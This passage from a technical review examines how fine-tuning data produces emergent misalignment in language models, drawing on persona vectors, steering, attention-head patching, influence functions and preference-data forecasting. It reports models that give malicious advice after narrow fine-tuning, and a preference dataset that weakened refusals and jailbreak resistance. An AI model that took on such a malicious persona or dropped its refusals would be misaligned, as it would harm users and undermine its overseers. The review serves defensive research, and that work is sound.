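$$\underbrace{Y(1,M_1)-Y(0,M_0)}_{30}=\underbrace{Y(1,M_1)-Y(1,M_0)}_{22}+\underbrace{Y(1,M_0)-Y(0,M_0)}_{8}$$

This equation always holds, but how to interpret the 22 points depends on several assumptions. Blocking must return the feature to its level in $M_0$. If the feature is moderately active in $M_0$ and the researcher sets it to zero, part of the drop comes from removing activity that the dataset never caused. Blocking must also change nothing else in the model except what the feature affects.

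The split can also depend on which model the researcher changes. Raising the feature to $M_1$ in the original model might add only 12 points, because the feature needs something else that the dataset changed. The measured effect would then be 22 points from blocking the feature and 12 from inducing it, and both figures would be correct. If either of two features is enough to cause the behaviour, blocking only one changes nothing, even though both are involved. Overlapping datasets cause the same problem in leave-one-out experiments.

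Some studies estimate statistically how much of an effect passes through each mediator. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations so that it declined fewer questions. They estimated that 67% of the effect passed through one mediator and 26% through another, and that the direct effect was another 39% of the total. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the statistical model was nonlinear, so they are better for comparing routes than for dividing up an effect exactly.

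An analysis that only observes the mediator is also vulnerable to what *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) calls mediator–outcome confounding, where a third variable influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, hostile questions might activate a feature and also provoke harmful answers, even if the feature has no effect on the answers. Setting the feature's level directly avoids this problem, as long as the intervention doesn't directly change anything else.

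### Persona vectors

The best-studied candidate mediators are persona vectors, directions in a model's activation space that correspond to character traits such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), showed that they predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. Adding activation along a persona vector induced misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment.

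To extract a vector for evil, researchers prompt a model to answer some questions maliciously and others harmlessly. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The researchers average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind, and the vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{evil}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

To steer a model, they add a multiple of $v$ to its activations at one layer while it writes.

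In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, for the origin of these directions. Unfinished models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what he would do. They could extract usable vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form even earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text.

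Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, though the vectors changed considerably during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final version, where 1 means the same direction. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus 8B, except that most of its evil vectors from earlier checkpoints had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

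These results help explain how a few thousand examples of insecure code can change a model's answers about unrelated subjects. The model already has a direction for malicious characters, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen it. *Where is the Mind?* adds that strengthening it can lower the training loss more efficiently than learning the narrow behaviour alone. But finding an early direction that can steer a model doesn't prove that a particular dataset acts through it, and the study didn't test which pretraining documents created the direction.

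In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. The researchers then traced the features to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But they concluded that relevant meaning alone isn't enough for text to induce emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a model, is also important. A developer who used the features' apparent meaning to predict the effect of new data would therefore have been wrong.

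### Blocking and inducing emergent misalignment

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, carried out both the blocking and the inducing test on Qwen2.5 14B. The candidate was a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, that Nadaf extracted before any fine-tuning. The model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated each intervention with a random subspace as a control:

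| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed only after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment disappeared | No reduction |
| Added to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers | No misaligned answers |

The timing of the block made a large difference. In the 30-point example, these results would give 30 points if the researcher blocked the subspace during training but only about 11 if they blocked it afterwards. Blocking during training tests whether misalignment can develop without the subspace, and blocking afterwards tests whether an already misaligned model still depends on it. A statement such as "22 of 30 points" should therefore include the timing of the block.

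The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The model's score for giving bad advice in the trained subject fell from 0.90 to zero, although Nadaf had set the maximum acceptable drop at 0.05 beforehand. The block may have removed a route to broad misalignment, or it may have made the model unable to represent a bad adviser. The narrow score comes from the same alignment rating as the main result, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

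Attention heads can be mediators too. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards a misalignment direction. They then took the five highest-ranked heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced their output with the original model's:

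| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures are rates of misaligned answers, and the last column is an average over ten sets of heads from the same layers. Using the original model's output comes close to $M_0$ in the equation, because it avoids setting the heads to an arbitrary value. The answers didn't become less coherent.

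For financial advice and sports, the selected heads clearly matter much more than random ones. The medical result is less clear because replacing random heads also lowered the rate by 5 points, so about a third of the 16-point drop may have little to do with which heads were replaced. Each rate comes from 16 answers to each of nine prompts, and the researchers trained each model only once.

Three heads were in the top five for all three models. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the output of these heads from one fine-tuned model into another, the transplant restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference between fixed answers. The three datasets may therefore act partly through the same components, at least in models with the same starting point.

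### Evidence for several routes

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to selected autoencoder features during fine-tuning. This suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment gradually returned over further passes, even with a strong penalty. A new search found other features in the same layer that could steer the model, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. The original features were one important route to misalignment, but with enough training it could develop through others.

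Fine-tuning can also weaken features that normally prevent bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports several features that had become less active in misaligned models. Restoring them made the models aligned again, but suppressing them in the original model often misaligned it only to a limited extent. These features may restrain misalignment that starts elsewhere, in which case restoring them would realign a model whatever had caused its misalignment.

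*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. Two methods of steering the model towards honesty raised the honesty score to 79% and 75%, well above its original level. However, 24% and 21% of its answers remained misaligned, so lost honesty can't explain the whole effect.

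A mediator that accounts for one dataset's effect may not account for another's. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model made it less misaligned, but removing a direction found in a version trained on insecure code made it more misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consisted of advice, which may be one reason the attention heads they identified were interchangeable.

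Predictions based on internal measurements can also be wrong. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. After full training, however, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that changes in gradients and in the fine-tuned parameters didn't reliably coincide with the onset of misalignment, and that the onset was sensitive to superficial properties of the training data.

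### Tracing a feature back to the data

Once researchers have a direction for a behaviour, they can look for the training examples that strengthened it. Kowal and colleagues do this with Concept Influence, which replaces the answer in an influence function with an internal feature. If $a(x)$ is the model's activations on a test input $x$, the strength of feature $v$ is $f_v(x)=v^{T}a(x)$, and the score of training example $z$ is

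$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x)^{T}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The rest of the formula is the same as for an ordinary influence function, and a positive score means the same thing, although the paper omits the minus sign.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by filtering and retraining on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half made up of extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mathematics with mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained Qwen model less "evil" in every case, according to a judge model, while training only on those examples made it more "evil". Concept Influence separated the examples better than an ordinary influence function on all four datasets.

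Gradients make both methods slow, so the researchers also tested two approximations that need only activations. They treat the Hessian and the other matrices in the calculation as if they had no effect. Projection difference compares the activations on the training answer $y$ with those on the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt:

$$v^{T}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

The vector filter drops the second term, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. The table gives the time for 1,000 training examples:

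| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to an influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | About 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times as fast |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times as fast |

The first two times leave out the work of inverting the Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

The fast methods worked well when the training examples resembled the behaviour, as bad medical advice does. They were much less reliable for mathematical mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum may not activate an "evil" direction when the model reads it, even if training on many wrong sums strengthens that direction. The gradient methods have an advantage here because they estimate how training would change the model.

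The vector filter did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on all of it raised a model's conversation score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8.

Filtering and retraining show that a method can find influential data, but not whether that data acts through $v$, which may just be a good marker of harmful text. Researchers could test this by training on the highest-scoring examples while blocking $v$ and checking whether the model still becomes more evil.

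### Which text makes induction heads form

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads, a well-understood type of component that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. The researchers put a measure of how well a head does this into an influence function restricted to the head's own parameters.

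They tested the scores on Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, during the part of pretraining in which these heads form. In some runs they left the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, out of the parameter updates. In others they inserted extra copies of those samples. The heads formed more slowly without the samples and faster with the extra copies, while removing or repeating random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all conditions.

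The heads still formed without the high-scoring samples, only later, although the paper describes those samples as necessary for the heads to develop. In another test, the heads continued to strengthen even when the researchers left out a random 95% of the samples in a short stretch of training, so the useful signal must be spread widely through the corpus. A comparison would show a large effect of the data in the middle of this period but almost none at the end.

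Many of the highest-scoring samples were repetitive text such as LaTeX, XML and meaningless repeated strings. Ordinary prose also repeats names and phrases, which could explain why other text can replace these samples. The experiments removed particular samples but left plenty of repetition in the corpus, so they don't show whether heads could form without any repetition.

The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the high-scoring samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% across four model sizes, measured when the additions ended. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model worked better in the 160-million-parameter model than the larger model's own patterns. These results are good evidence that the researchers had identified a relevant property of the data.

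The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the strength of their induction heads. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. But repetitive text could improve the heads and the ability separately, and Chen and colleagues accept that hidden confounders are possible. Earlier experiments support their view more directly, because disabling the heads in trained models damaged learning from examples in the prompt.

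### Predicting what preference data will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues analysed Dolci, an open preference dataset that pairs chosen answers with rejected ones, to forecast what a model would learn from it. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more common in the chosen answers. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the dataset and measured how those features changed in the model's own answers.

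The predicted and actual changes agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. Predictions of how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.58. Some of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

In some parts of the Dolci dataset, the chosen answers were more likely than the rejected ones to comply with unsafe requests. The researchers therefore expected training on it to make the model less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Benchmark results matched this prediction, and training on Dolci also weakened refusals of harmful requests in other models of up to 70 billion parameters. The prediction is impressive because developers often use preference training to make models safer. But the researchers used the features here to describe the text, so the correct prediction doesn't prove that the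 data changes the model through those features, and another good text classifier might have led to the same prediction.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted behaviour:

- Data filtering removes examples or tokens that express the behaviour.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards, so that the model can associate the behaviour with the request.
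- Activation steering adds a direction for the behaviour during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it.
- Reward shaping subtracts a feature score $s$ from the reward $r$, giving $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

The researchers first planted traits such as cheerfulness or a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the training examples. The interventions generally reduced these traits, though filtering tokens worked less well for traits spread through a whole answer. Restoring the safeguards was harder. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The researchers couldn't get consistent improvements from inoculation prompting.

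Steering the chosen answers towards refusal could backfire because it reduced the refusal direction's effect on the trained model. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model learns to compensate for the intervention. Steering the rejected answers worked better. Nadaf cites a related result by Drake and Eberstadt, in which steering a model away from a bad persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

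Interventions that targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, often also reduced others, such as emojis and tables. Autoencoder features were more specific but had weaker effects. For four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattery in physics discussions, the best interventions reduced the average level, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented web links. Filtering out questionable fan fiction didn't fully prevent the model from writing more of it. The researchers found a larger cluster of such stories in the data from an earlier training stage.

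### Damage, wrong labels and small models

Blocking a subspace can look like a successful mediation test when it has damaged the model. Nadaf's subspace overlapped considerably with a direction linked to acting as an assistant, so removing the subspace might have disrupted that role. Nadaf repeated the test after excluding the overlap and still found no misaligned answers. The random subspace is a weaker control than it seems, because it had the same number of directions but may have carried much less of the model's activity. A better control would match both the number of directions and the amount of activity.

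Researchers should also apply the block to a model fine-tuned on harmless data and test general abilities before and after. Haseeb and Tahir did both, but their ability test had only 30 mathematics questions, too few to detect a modest loss. Inducing the behaviour in an undamaged model is also a useful check, because general damage is unlikely to produce fluent, consistently malicious answers. But strong steering can push activations to levels that training would never produce, so researchers should use several steering strengths and compare them with the change the dataset caused.

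Feature labels are another weak point. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026), two researchers rated the automatically written labels and gave them an average quality score of 0.76 out of 1. One feature responded both to harmful prompts requesting conspiracy stories and to harmless prompts about extracting subject lines from company emails. A simple formula based on 75 features correctly predicted whether the model would refuse a request 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

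A wrong label doesn't invalidate a blocking experiment, which tests the direction itself, but it does undermine any forecast based on the label. If researchers label a direction "hostility", they should check that it responds to hostile text in unfamiliar wording and not to polite text that contains the same words. They can then train the model on new examples of both kinds.

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and much of it concerns behaviours that researchers planted. Planted behaviours are useful for checking a method, but they may be simpler and stronger than anything an ordinary dataset produces. The work on GPT-4o, the 70-billion-parameter models and Dolci shows that researchers can apply these tools at larger scales and to real data, but tests that include all four steps are still rare.

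Explanations are harder to test for pretraining data. Researchers can compare the same heads and directions in two fine-tuned versions of one model because both share a starting point, but heads and directions don't correspond across models that start from different random parameters. To test whether Reddit raises bias through hostility, a researcher would have to extract a hostility direction separately from each model, using the same prompts. They would then hold hostility at the average level of the models trained without Reddit and measure the gap in bias again. If the gap shrinks much more than it does with random directions of similar strength, hostility is probably part of how Reddit raises bias.
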